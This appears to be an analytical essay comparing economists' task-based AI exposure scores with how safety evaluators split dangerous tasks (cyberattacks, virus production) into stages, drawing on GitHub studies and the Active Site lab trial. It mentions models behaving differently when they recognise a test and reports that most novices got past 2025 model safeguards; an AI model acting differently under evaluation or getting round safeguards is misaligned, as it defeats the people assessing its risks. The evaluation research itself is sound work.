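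Repeating the test doesn't help, since every run may have the same defect. Evaluators would have to compare how the model behaves in settings that look like tests with how it behaves in settings that look like normal use, but many dangerous tasks have no realistic version of normal use.

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it can do the task, even if the test conditions affected its behavior. A finding that the model failed, or that it rarely misbehaves, is less certain because the model might act differently elsewhere. Developers rely on these less certain findings when they rule out a capability.

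Test recognition isn't a problem for economists who score occupations, because the description of a cashier's tasks is the same whoever reads it. Research on exposure scores has therefore never needed a remedy for it, and evaluators will have to develop their own.

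## What is lost when a job is broken into tasks?

Even if raters labelled every task correctly, a job's exposure score could still be misleading because of how the labels are combined. Nearly all exposure scores average the labels, so a job with five equally weighted tasks, three of them exposed, scores 0.6 regardless of which three they are or what order the worker does the tasks in. Averaging also assumes that AI's help with one task doesn't change the value of the others.

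Adding up tasks is still better than judging a whole occupation at a glance. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites work by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn showing that task-based estimates of automation risk are often lower than occupation-level ones, presumably because raters who see a list of tasks are reminded of the parts a machine can't do. Adding up tasks also doesn't require information about how they fit together, which O\*NET doesn't record.

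### Work that no list records

A score can only add up the tasks on its list. The designers of the British survey behind Henseke and colleagues' index chose its 44 activities to measure generic skills, not to catalogue everything people do at work. Henseke and colleagues estimated how much working time the activities cover by relating workers' usual hours to the number and importance of the activities they reported. The answer was about a third. Coverage ranged from 17% for machine operatives to 46% for sales and customer service staff. (These are regression estimates, since nobody timed the workers.)

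The index averages over the recorded activities, which assumes that the missing two thirds of the job is as exposed as the recorded third. Henseke and colleagues compared this assumption with two extreme ones by checking how well each version of the index predicted which workers said they used AI. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI user has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-user, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The original index had an AUC of 0.72. The AUC fell to 0.66 when they treated all the unrecorded time as unexposed, and to 0.52 when they treated it all as fully exposed.

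The drop to 0.52 is less informative than it looks because it depends on an assumption few people would have believed, that all the hours missing from the survey are fully exposed. If G is a worker's score and S is the share of hours the survey covers, the score under this assumption is GS + (1 − S). A professional with a score of 0.5 and coverage of 36% rises to 0.82, while a machine operative with a score of 0.25 and coverage of 17% rises to 0.87. The operative overtakes the professional only because the survey records less of the operative's work.

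The test rules out one implausible assumption and counts against another, but it doesn't show that unrecorded work resembles recorded work. The index would rank workers just as well if professionals' unrecorded hours were mostly exposed and operatives' mostly weren't. The level of the score is much less certain, because the professional's true figure could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.82, depending on what they do in the other 64% of the week.

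O\*NET's task lists are specific to each occupation, which may help them cover more of its work, but they average only about 20 tasks. Economists who use them also scale the weights of the listed tasks to add up to one, so they make the same assumption about any work the lists leave out.

### Coordination, checking and new work

A list of tasks leaves out the work of handing a half-finished job from one worker to another. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model this as a hand-off cost, because somebody has to explain what has been done and why. They give the example of a professor who wipes the board. A university could pay someone else much less to do it, but the professor would have to stop the lecture to find that person and explain what was wanted. An exposure score can rate board-wiping and lecturing separately, but it doesn't include the hand-off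 between them.

AI also creates checking work, sometimes for someone other than the person who used it. Scientific American reports that some engineers end up helping co-workers who have produced incomplete software with AI, and that some open-source projects are getting more poor AI-written submissions, which take up their core developers' time. A rater could correctly judge that AI halves the time needed to write a piece of code but overlook the extra time needed to review it.

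Workers in the same occupation also differ in how much they gain from AI. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in the work of 160,097 software developers. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced programmers became more productive. An occupation-level score is the same for both groups. Even a measure of actual use, if taken as a measure of benefit, would wrongly rank the less experienced programmers higher.

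One partial remedy is to rate the tasks in individual job adverts, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does. This captures differences between two employers' versions of the same job. But the paper's prompt has the rater assume a worker of average expertise, so the ratings can't capture the difference between a novice and an expert.

Finally, a fixed list can't include tasks that don't exist yet. *The Agentic Economy* summarises Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that automation takes tasks away from workers but that new tasks may restore some demand for labour. Exposure scores count only the first effect. New tasks are hard to observe, as the British survey shows. Average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24, and Henseke and colleagues found that nearly all the rise came from people moving into more exposed occupations, with almost no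 change in the mix of tasks within occupations. But they built the index from the same set of activities in both waves, so a worker who had started correcting a chatbot's drafts would have had to report that work as "reading" or "spotting problems".

A longer task list could fix some of these omissions, but adding up the tasks would still require assuming that each contributes independently. Two groups of economists have proposed replacing the sum with a different calculation.

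### When task qualities multiply

Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) builds on a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, who named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an O-ring model, the quality of the final product is the quality of each task multiplied together:

output = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅

When a job's output is the product of its tasks, failing completely at any one task reduces the output to zero. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor as concluding that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. In Gans and Goldfarb's version of this argument, workers also move the time they save to their remaining tasks.

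Suppose a data scientist has five tasks: defining a business question, fetching the data, analysing it, drafting a report and presenting the findings. The example comes from Demirer, Horton and colleagues, but the numbers here are invented. Each task takes eight hours by hand and has a quality of 0.8, and the output is the product of the five qualities, 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. AI can do the middle three tasks in half the time at the same quality, so the additive exposure score is 3/5, or 0.6.

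AI saves the data scientist 12 hours. If spending those hours on the question and the presentation raises the quality of both to 0.9, output rises by 27% to 0.41 (0.8³ × 0.9²). The exposure score of 0.6 suggests that AI could largely take over the job, but in the O-ring calculation AI helps the data scientist produce better work.

Now suppose that AI also improves the three middle tasks, from 0.8 to 0.95. Before AI, replacing an ordinary presenter (0.8) with a good one (0.9) would have raised output by 0.04. With AI, the same improvement in presenting multiplies a larger number, so it raises output by 0.07, which makes the skill worth two thirds more even though presenting itself hasn't changed.

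Multiplication also compounds small losses. If AI did each of the three tasks slightly worse than the worker, at 0.75, and the worker did not put the saved time back into the job, output would fall by 18%. A rater looking at one task at a time might well accept each loss as "equivalent quality".

Another job with the same exposure score can fare differently. A building surveyor looks up a property's records, inspects the building, writes up the notes, meets the client and drafts the final report. Suppose AI can again halve the time for three of the five tasks, this time the records, notes and report, so the surveyor also scores 0.6. If the surveyor already inspects every room and answers all the client's questions, 12 more hours won't improve either task. The output stays at 0.33, and the more likely result is that the firm needs fewer surveyor hours per building.

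### When neighbouring tasks go together

The order of the tasks doesn't affect either calculation. Demirer, Horton and colleagues argue that order matters a great deal, because a worker who gives AI several consecutive tasks may need to check only the last one.

In their model, a worker can do a task by hand or give it to AI. An AI attempt succeeds with probability q. Each attempt costs the worker t hours of prompting and checking, and the worker repeats it until it succeeds, which takes t/q hours on average. The worker can also give AI a "chain" of neighbouring tasks and check only the final result. The attempt then succeeds only if every task in the chain does, so the expected time is

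t(last task) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

A longer chain fails more often but needs only one check per attempt.

Suppose t is 3.6 hours and q is 0.9 for each exposed task in the data scientist's job. Handled separately, each task takes 3.6/0.9, or 4 hours, half the time it takes by hand. Handled as a chain, all three together take 3.6/0.9³, or 4.9 hours. With 16 hours for the question and the presentation, the whole project takes 20.9 hours instead of 40.

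The surveyor's exposed tasks have the same t and q, but an inspection or a meeting that AI can't do separates each one from the next, so they can't be chained. The three exposed tasks take 12 hours when done separately, and the other two take 16, for a total of 28 hours.

| Rule | Data scientist | Surveyor |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up: exposure score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| O-ring: change in the quality of the output | +27% | none |
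| Chaining: hours saved out of 40 | 19.1 | 12 |

The chaining result depends heavily on how long the final check takes. If checking three tasks' worth of work took three times as long as checking one, the chain would take 10.8/0.9³, or 14.8 hours, and the data scientist would do better to handle the tasks separately. Demirer, Horton and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains could take longer to check, and say that chaining is still worthwhile as long as the extra checking takes less time than doing the added task on its own. Their model also assumes that the worker notices any failure in the chain by looking at the final output, which seems optimistic when the output is a report based on the wrong data.

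Chaining can even lead a firm to give AI a task that AI does badly. In one of the paper's examples, AI gets the middle of three tasks right only 30% of the time. On its own, that task takes 6 units of time by hand and nearly 12 with AI, so a rater would correctly call it unexposed. But the task before it takes 25 units by hand, and AI almost always gets it right. Choosing the faster option for each task separately takes 35.4 units in total. Giving AI all three as a chain takes 15.6, because the worker no longer has to do the first task by hand or check AI's work on it. The prediction for the middle task would therefore be wrong even if every task were labeled correctly.

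The model also implies that steady progress in AI can have sudden effects. In a two-task example, the firm uses no AI until a measure of AI quality reaches 0.5, then uses it for only the easier task until quality reaches about 0.92, when it starts using AI for both. An economist who looked at the job when quality was 0.9 would see that AI had not spread to a new task since quality was 0.5, and might wrongly conclude that the harder task was safe from automation.

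### Is there evidence of chaining?

To test the model, Demirer, Horton and colleagues took task exposure from Eloundou and colleagues' human labels and actual AI use from conversations with Claude. They also needed the order in which workers do the tasks. O\*NET doesn't give this, so they asked GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks into a reasonable sequence.

Tasks that people use AI for tend to be next to each other. Runs of consecutive tasks involving AI averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings of each occupation's tasks. A task was also 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if its immediate neighbour did, though the difference fell to 4 to 6 points in comparisons within similar occupations or activities. Tasks two places away made no clear difference after those adjustments. This fits the model, but neighbouring tasks may also resemble each other in ways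 that the adjustments miss.

The stricter test is whether scattered exposure leads to less AI use than clustered exposure. Demirer, Horton and colleagues measure scatter as the number of separate pieces of work that would remain if AI handled every exposed task, divided by the number of tasks. The data scientist would have three pieces left (the question, the chain and the presentation), which gives 3/5, or 0.6. The surveyor would still have five, for a score of 1.

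Among O\*NET occupations, scatter had no detectable relationship with AI use once the share of exposed tasks was held constant. But in a second dataset, a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, one standard deviation more scatter was associated with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues suggest that the effect appears where the order of tasks is measured well. That is plausible, but they had to borrow the catalogue's exposure labels from the most similarly worded O\*NET tasks. Many steps had no match, so only 12% of the catalogue's steps count as exposed, compared with 44% in O\*NET. Neither dataset has both a reliable task order and reliable exposure labels. For now, the chaining model is more useful as a reason to distrust additive scores than as a replacement for them.

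### More code, few more releases

Software is a good place to study the gap between tasks and jobs because developers leave a record at each stage. They write lines of code in files and save related changes together (a "commit"). They then propose a batch of changes for others to review (a "pull request") and eventually publish a numbered version of the program (a "release").

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They used public activity and Microsoft's internal data to identify when each developer first used one of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code while the developer supervises; and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

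Developers might adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, so the study matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same week one year earlier. It didn't use matches from the same year because many of those developers may have been using AI without leaving a public trace. Adopters and their matches had similar trends before adoption. The estimates below are percentage changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's earlier average.

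| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured |

The widely quoted result, that coding activity rose by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, comes from adding across the rows for commits and releases. The two totals aren't quite comparable, because only the 180% includes autonomous agents. Without those agents, commits rose by 145%. The sums also combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025, so they don't describe any one group of developers. The release figures cover only the minority who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Even with these caveats, a large gap remains between the rise in commits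 and the rise in releases.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes: twice as much code is of little use to a reviewer with the same number of hours. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A, the next grows by

[0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

where they chose the constants to fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 54% more files (the actual figure was 51%). Repeating the calculation for each later stage gives 9% more releases, compared with an actual 10%. The formula also implies a ceiling. If AI wrote unlimited code and people did everything else as before, releases would still rise by only about 9%.

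The good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism because the formula has two adjustable constants and is matched to only five results. The results for autonomous agents are more persuasive, because these agents open pull requests themselves and their effect is much larger on pull requests than on commits. This is the pattern we would expect if a tool's benefit depends on which stage of the work it enters.

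Several other explanations remain open.

- AI tends to write longer code for the same job, which would inflate the top rows of the table. Demirer, Musolff and Yang point out that this can't explain the decline from commits to releases, and that commits didn't get smaller.
- Releases may simply take longer. Their increase built up gradually after adoption, and 30 weeks may be too short to see all of it.
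- Each release may contain more or better software. The study counts releases and has only indirect evidence of quality.
- Some of the extra code may be experiments that nobody meant to publish. The data cover only public projects, so they also miss most of what companies build for their own use.
- Part of the measured effect may be a burst of enthusiasm. Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool without AI, although Docker may also make people more productive.

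Evidence from app stores suggests that better or more useful software isn't the main explanation. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025's acceleration to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang say their data can't distinguish between the two.

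The study shows that economists can't infer a job's output from the gains on its most exposed task. But it doesn't show that adding up tasks is wrong, because adding up the hours spent on them would have predicted a similar result. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding 2.45 times as fast, in line with the 145% rise in commits. The release then takes 60 + 40/2.45, or about 76 hours, so the same developers can publish about 31% more releases. This calculation doesn't assume that task qualities multiply or that tasks form chains, only that the other 60 hours stay the same. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know how long developers spend on each stage before and after they adopt AI, which GitHub doesn't record.

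## Does success at separate steps predict success at a whole dangerous task?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang could compare developers' gains in writing code with the software those developers released. Safety evaluators can rarely make this kind of comparison, because nobody will let volunteers carry out a whole attack for real. Instead, they split the attack into stages, test how much an AI model helps with each one, and infer how much it would help with the whole attack.

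Evaluators can't average results across stages, as economists do with exposure labels, because an attacker who gets through six stages out of seven has usually achieved nothing. So they either look for the hardest stages or multiply the probabilities of success at each stage, much as the O-ring model multiplies the qualities of tasks.

### The stages of a cyberattack

Google DeepMind's method is an example of the search for hard stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of seven attack stages published by the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious code (weaponisation), gets it to the target (delivery), uses a flaw to run it (exploitation), secures a lasting foothold (installation), directs the compromised machines from outside (command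 and control), and carries out the attack's purpose, such as stealing data (actions on objectives).

The method has four steps:

1. Choose typical attacks. The team studied more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and settled on seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most time, money or skill. The team used incident data and experts' estimates of relative costs.
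3. Test the model on skills that matter at the bottlenecks. The team used 50 unpublished hacking challenges from the company Pattern Labs.
4. Estimate how far the model would reduce the attacker's costs at each stage.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues measure costs because they think the main danger is that AI will make it cheap to do what used to take experts months. They compare the method to measuring inflation with a basket of goods.

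An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges (22%). It succeeded on 40% of tests of operational security (mainly avoiding detection), 30% of malware development, 11% of information gathering and 6% of exploiting vulnerabilities. These scores are long out of date, but they show why it helps to separate the stages. The overall score does not show that the model did best at evasion, which earlier evaluations had often neglected, and worst at exploitation, which had received much more attention.

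Multiplying the four rates gives 0.08%, or about one success in 1,200 attempts. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues don't make this calculation, and the result would be a poor estimate of the danger. The model had only 30 commands per challenge, and a real attacker could try again. More importantly, a skilled attacker could do the exploitation themselves and use AI for everything else. A model's failure at a bottleneck is good evidence that it can't carry out the attack alone, but much weaker evidence that it can't help someone who already has the missing skill.

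Cyber evaluators can avoid some of this guesswork by building a practice network and letting a model attempt the whole attack, as AISI does. Practice attacks leave out some real obstacles, such as alert defenders, but they test whether a model can get from one stage to the next.

### From test scores to a probability

Some risk models put a number on the whole attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses a scenario with six steps. It begins with the attackers and their attempts, continues with three probabilities of success, each conditional on completing the steps before it, and ends with the damage from one successful attack. In simplified form,

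expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × damage per success

Consider 100 attackers who each make ten attempts at a three-step attack. If the steps have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and each successful attack causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $40 million. If AI raises the second probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the expected damage doubles. Overestimating any one of the probabilities by a factor of two would also double the estimated damage.

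*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) maps AI models' benchmark scores onto the probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it. It divides an attack into tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data. If sᵢ means that the attacker succeeds at tactic i, the probability of a successful attack is

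P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". The model needs to condition only on the previous tactic, because an attacker who completed that one must also have completed all the earlier ones. If a tactic requires several techniques, the model multiplies their expected probabilities.

A calculation like this depends on three assumptions. One is that the list of stages is complete, because omitting a stage overstates the attacker's chance of success. If an attacker has an 80% chance at each of seven stages, the chance of completing all seven is 21%. If the list omits an eighth stage with a 50% chance, the true figure is about 10%.

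A missing route has the opposite effect. Suppose the listed route works 2% of the time. An intruder who can't find a flaw in the company's software can instead trick an employee into giving up a password, which works 10% of the time. If the two chances are independent, the intruder gets in 11.8% of the time.

The last assumption, independence, is easier to miss because the formula doesn't require it. P(s₂ | s₁) is the chance of passing the second stage *among attackers who have passed the first*, but a benchmark, or a trial with ordinary volunteers, usually measures the chance among everybody. An evaluator who puts that number into the formula is assuming that people who passed the first stage are no better than average at the second. The rule for combining techniques also assumes independence, unless the probabilities already account for earlier successes.

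Multiplying average success rates across stages can greatly underestimate success at the whole task if attackers differ in skill. For example, if one attacker in ten has an 80% chance at each of three stages and the rest have a 5% chance, the average success rate at each stage is 12.5%. Multiplying the averages predicts that 0.2% of attackers will complete all three stages. The true figure is 5.1%, about 26 times as high, and nearly all the successes come from the skilled tenth.

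*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes its networks as a starting point that makes the assumptions explicit so that researchers can relax them later. To relax these assumptions, they need data on the same people at several stages.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site's laboratory trial provides such data. From June to August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Most participants were undergraduates. The trial used low-risk biological materials and a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own.

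Hong and colleagues designed the trial so that neither the participants' backgrounds nor the assessors' expectations should favour one group. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups' work together, so the assessors didn't know who had used AI, though the participants knew whether they had it. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial and wrote their analysis code before they learned who was in which group.

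The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks, so they had to work out what to do and what to use.

Three of the five tasks formed the "core sequence": cell culture (keeping human cells alive), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Active Site reports the success rates for the separate tasks in its summary.

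| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the trial's main outcome. Only nine participants finished, four with AI and five without, so the ratio's 95% confidence interval is very wide (0.24 to 2.62).

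None of the differences on separate tasks was statistically significant in the full sample either. Cell culture came closest. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 62.5% of the group without AI. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

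### Multiplying the three tasks

If success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, the share of people who completed all three would be the product of the three rates:

- With AI: 0.688 × 0.156 × 0.182 = 0.0195
- Internet only: 0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118 = 0.0121

An evaluator who had only the success rates for the separate steps would therefore predict completion rates of 1.95% with AI and 1.21% without, a ratio of about 1.6. At those rates, one or two people in the AI group and one in the other would finish. The actual completion rate was 2.7 times the prediction with AI and 5.5 times the prediction without it.

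The evaluator would have badly underestimated how many novices could do all three tasks. Nine finishers are too few to refute the prediction that AI would help. The AI group had fewer finishers, but a ratio of 1.6 is still well within the trial's confidence interval.

Part of the excess comes from the trial's rules, which required participants to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Multiplying by the cell-culture rate therefore counts that requirement twice. Another part comes from participants who left or missed many sessions and mostly failed at everything. The next table shows the results after removing these two effects in turn.

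| Actual completion rate divided by predicted rate | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all three tasks | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Multiply only cloning and virus production | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| The same, for people who attended at least 35 sessions | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The rest presumably reflects differences between people in ability, care and persistence. Hong and colleagues also found that statistical models predicted the results considerably better when they gave each participant their own skill level, although the trial's rules and the dropouts probably contributed to that improvement too.

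The link between tasks doesn't have to be strong. If two tasks have success rates p and q, and success at one has a correlation of ρ with success at the other, then

P(both) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The trial's figures imply that success at cloning and success at virus production have a correlation of about 0.17 in the AI group and 0.35 in the internet group. Such modest correlations matter because success is rare. If two stages each have a 10% success rate, a correlation of 0.3 raises the chance of passing both from 1% to 3.7%. If each stage has an 80% success rate, the same correlation raises it only from 64% to 69%. Assuming independence in a risk model therefore causes the largest proportional errors when the estimated probability of an attack is very low.

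Hong and colleagues allowed for such a link when they planned the trial. For the internet group, they assumed success rates of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production, which multiply to 13%. They also assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production, which is how they arrived at an expected completion rate of 18.8%. Their larger mistake was about the difficulty of the tasks. They assumed that 58.5% of the internet group and 85.5% of the AI group would succeed at cloning, but only 18% and 16% did. (Outside forecasters also expected too many successes overall, as Parry and colleagues found.)

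### Where the AI group lost its lead

Because everyone who produced virus had already passed cell culture, the conditional probabilities that a risk model needs follow from the trial's counts.

| Hurdle | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed cell culture | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 1.25 |
| Of those, produced virus | 14 of 53 (26%) | 9 of 42 (21%) | 1.23 |
| Of those, also succeeded at cloning | 4 of 14 (29%) | 5 of 9 (56%) | 0.51 |

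The three ratios multiply to 0.79, the trial's main result. The AI group lost its lead at the last step, which 4 of its 14 people finished, compared with 5 of 9 in the other group. A difference that large could easily be luck. If two more people had finished in the AI group and two fewer in the other, the overall ratio would have been about 2.

Still, the table shows that a gain at one step can disappear by the end of the task. The AI group had 11 more successes at cell culture and five more at virus production, but one fewer person completed the whole task. If most of the people AI helps through one step then get stuck at another, success rates can rise at several steps without any more people finishing.

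Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group was ahead on all except the final completion of cloning. This count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to show up again at every later step. A model of how far each person got is a better summary. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

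The trial also shows how an evaluator can mistake a common step for a necessary one. In the AI group, 10 people reached the official halfway milestone for virus production, but 14 met the final standard, which Hong and colleagues had lowered after the trial but before they knew who was in which group. At least four people therefore succeeded without reaching the milestone. A risk model that required the milestone would have treated their success as impossible.

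After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

A 1.42-fold gain on a typical task can mean a different gain on the whole sequence. If three independent tasks each gained that much, the rate of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or nearly threefold. Hong and colleagues' model, which allows for differences between tasks and between people, estimates a 1.32-fold gain for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is higher than the observed 0.79 because the model also uses the results of the separate tasks. It seems the best single estimate from the trial, but it assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related.

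Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Even completing all three core tasks was easier than a real project would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't make participants use the product of one task in the next. In a continuous project, an unnoticed mistake at one stage can ruin later stages. These completion rates therefore probably overstate what the same people could do outside the trial in the same time.

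### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains on biology tasks that novices could do at a computer. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of tasks. Ten of them took the question-and-answer tests, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each and in only one of those two conditions.

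Novices were about 5% accurate without AI and just over 17% accurate with it, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate treats an odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies. The AI group scored higher on seven of the eight sets. The largest gap was on a coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, where the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without.

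The exception was a long virology design task, on which people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582. The results don't really show that AI helps with short questions but not with long projects. AI helped a great deal on the coding task, which wasn't a short question. On the virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the work that AI could have saved. The AI models didn't receive the paper, and the human participants' instructions accidentally omitted a required section.

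The two studies more plausibly differ because AI can produce much of the work that a computer-based test marks. A participant can copy a model's answer or run its code, whereas someone in a laboratory has to turn its advice into physical work. The computer-based study also didn't measure whether participants could complete a whole project. A novice who answers more questions correctly may still miss an answer that the project depends on.

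The study does provide some evidence about getting past a model's safeguards, a stage that the Active Site trial skipped. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty with this. The safeguards on models available in 2025 would therefore probably have done little to lower the overall probability in a stage-by-stage calculation.

### Was the problem the advice or the lab work?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the Active Site trial shows AI can explain laboratory work but can't teach the manual skill it requires. Researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the conversation logs and laboratory notebooks to see where participants went wrong in molecular cloning.

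The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded at the task, which suggests that most of the difficulty was in the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 29 people used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from these 29, the success rate for the hands-on work was 41%.

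The reanalysis therefore attributes a large share of the failures to planning rather than laboratory work, and a language model should be able to help with planning. Another 31 people requested materials but had an unworkable plan. If they had received good advice and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 people in the AI group would have completed the task instead of 12.

That figure is probably too high because it again assumes independence. People who didn't notice a bad plan may also have been less careful at the bench. The reanalysis also doesn't show that AI gave worse advice than a web search would have. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates.

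Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. The trial is therefore a weak guide to how much current models could help a novice. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

The users may also have been part of the problem, given that 40% never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

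A determined attacker could also spend more than eight weeks on the work and would have a stronger motive than hourly pay and a completion bonus. Extra time would probably raise completion rates in both groups, but it may not raise the ratio between them, because people without AI might eventually find the same answers.

### Experts and autonomous agents

METR points out that the trial tested only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do. AI might add more danger by helping people who are already competent. For example, an expert with a 90% chance of success at four of a project's five stages, but only 10% at the fifth, would complete the project 6.6% of the time. If AI raised the chance at the fifth stage to 50%, the expert would complete it 33% of the time.

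If a novice has a 20% chance of success at every stage, the same help at one stage raises the chance of completing the project from 0.03% to 0.08%. The relative gain is still 2.5-fold, but the absolute gain is tiny because the novice still has only a 20% chance at each of the other four stages. AI would add as many successful attacks through novices as through experts only if there were about 550 novices for every expert among would-be attackers.

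This calculation doesn't settle which group matters more, because there are far more novices than experts. The answer depends on how many people in each group want to cause mass harm, which no laboratory trial can measure. An expert may also have no single weak stage for AI to fix. But a trial that finds little benefit for novices doesn't show that experts would benefit just as little. METR says studies of expert teams would be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

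AI agents that do laboratory work themselves would make novices' lack of skill matter less. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for robots and instruments, but people designed the experiments and operated the bench. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which a language model guided a robot through a DNA assembly. A human assistant photographed the equipment for the model and told it where the reagents and DNA were. Agents can therefore take over some stages, but people still did important work in both tests.

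Choosing what to do next may be a harder stage for agents than writing the instructions. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked each agent to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria on average. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. (The criteria came from what the laboratory had actually decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice.)

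Each decision had 20 to 22 criteria, so a score of 41% doesn't mean that an agent made two decisions in five correctly. The score also doesn't give the chance of completing a project, which might need many good decisions in a row. If an agent had a 41% chance of making each decision correctly, it would make five in a row correctly about 1% of the time. But a real agent could notice that an experiment had failed and try another, so multiplying the chances for each decision could again give far too low a figure.

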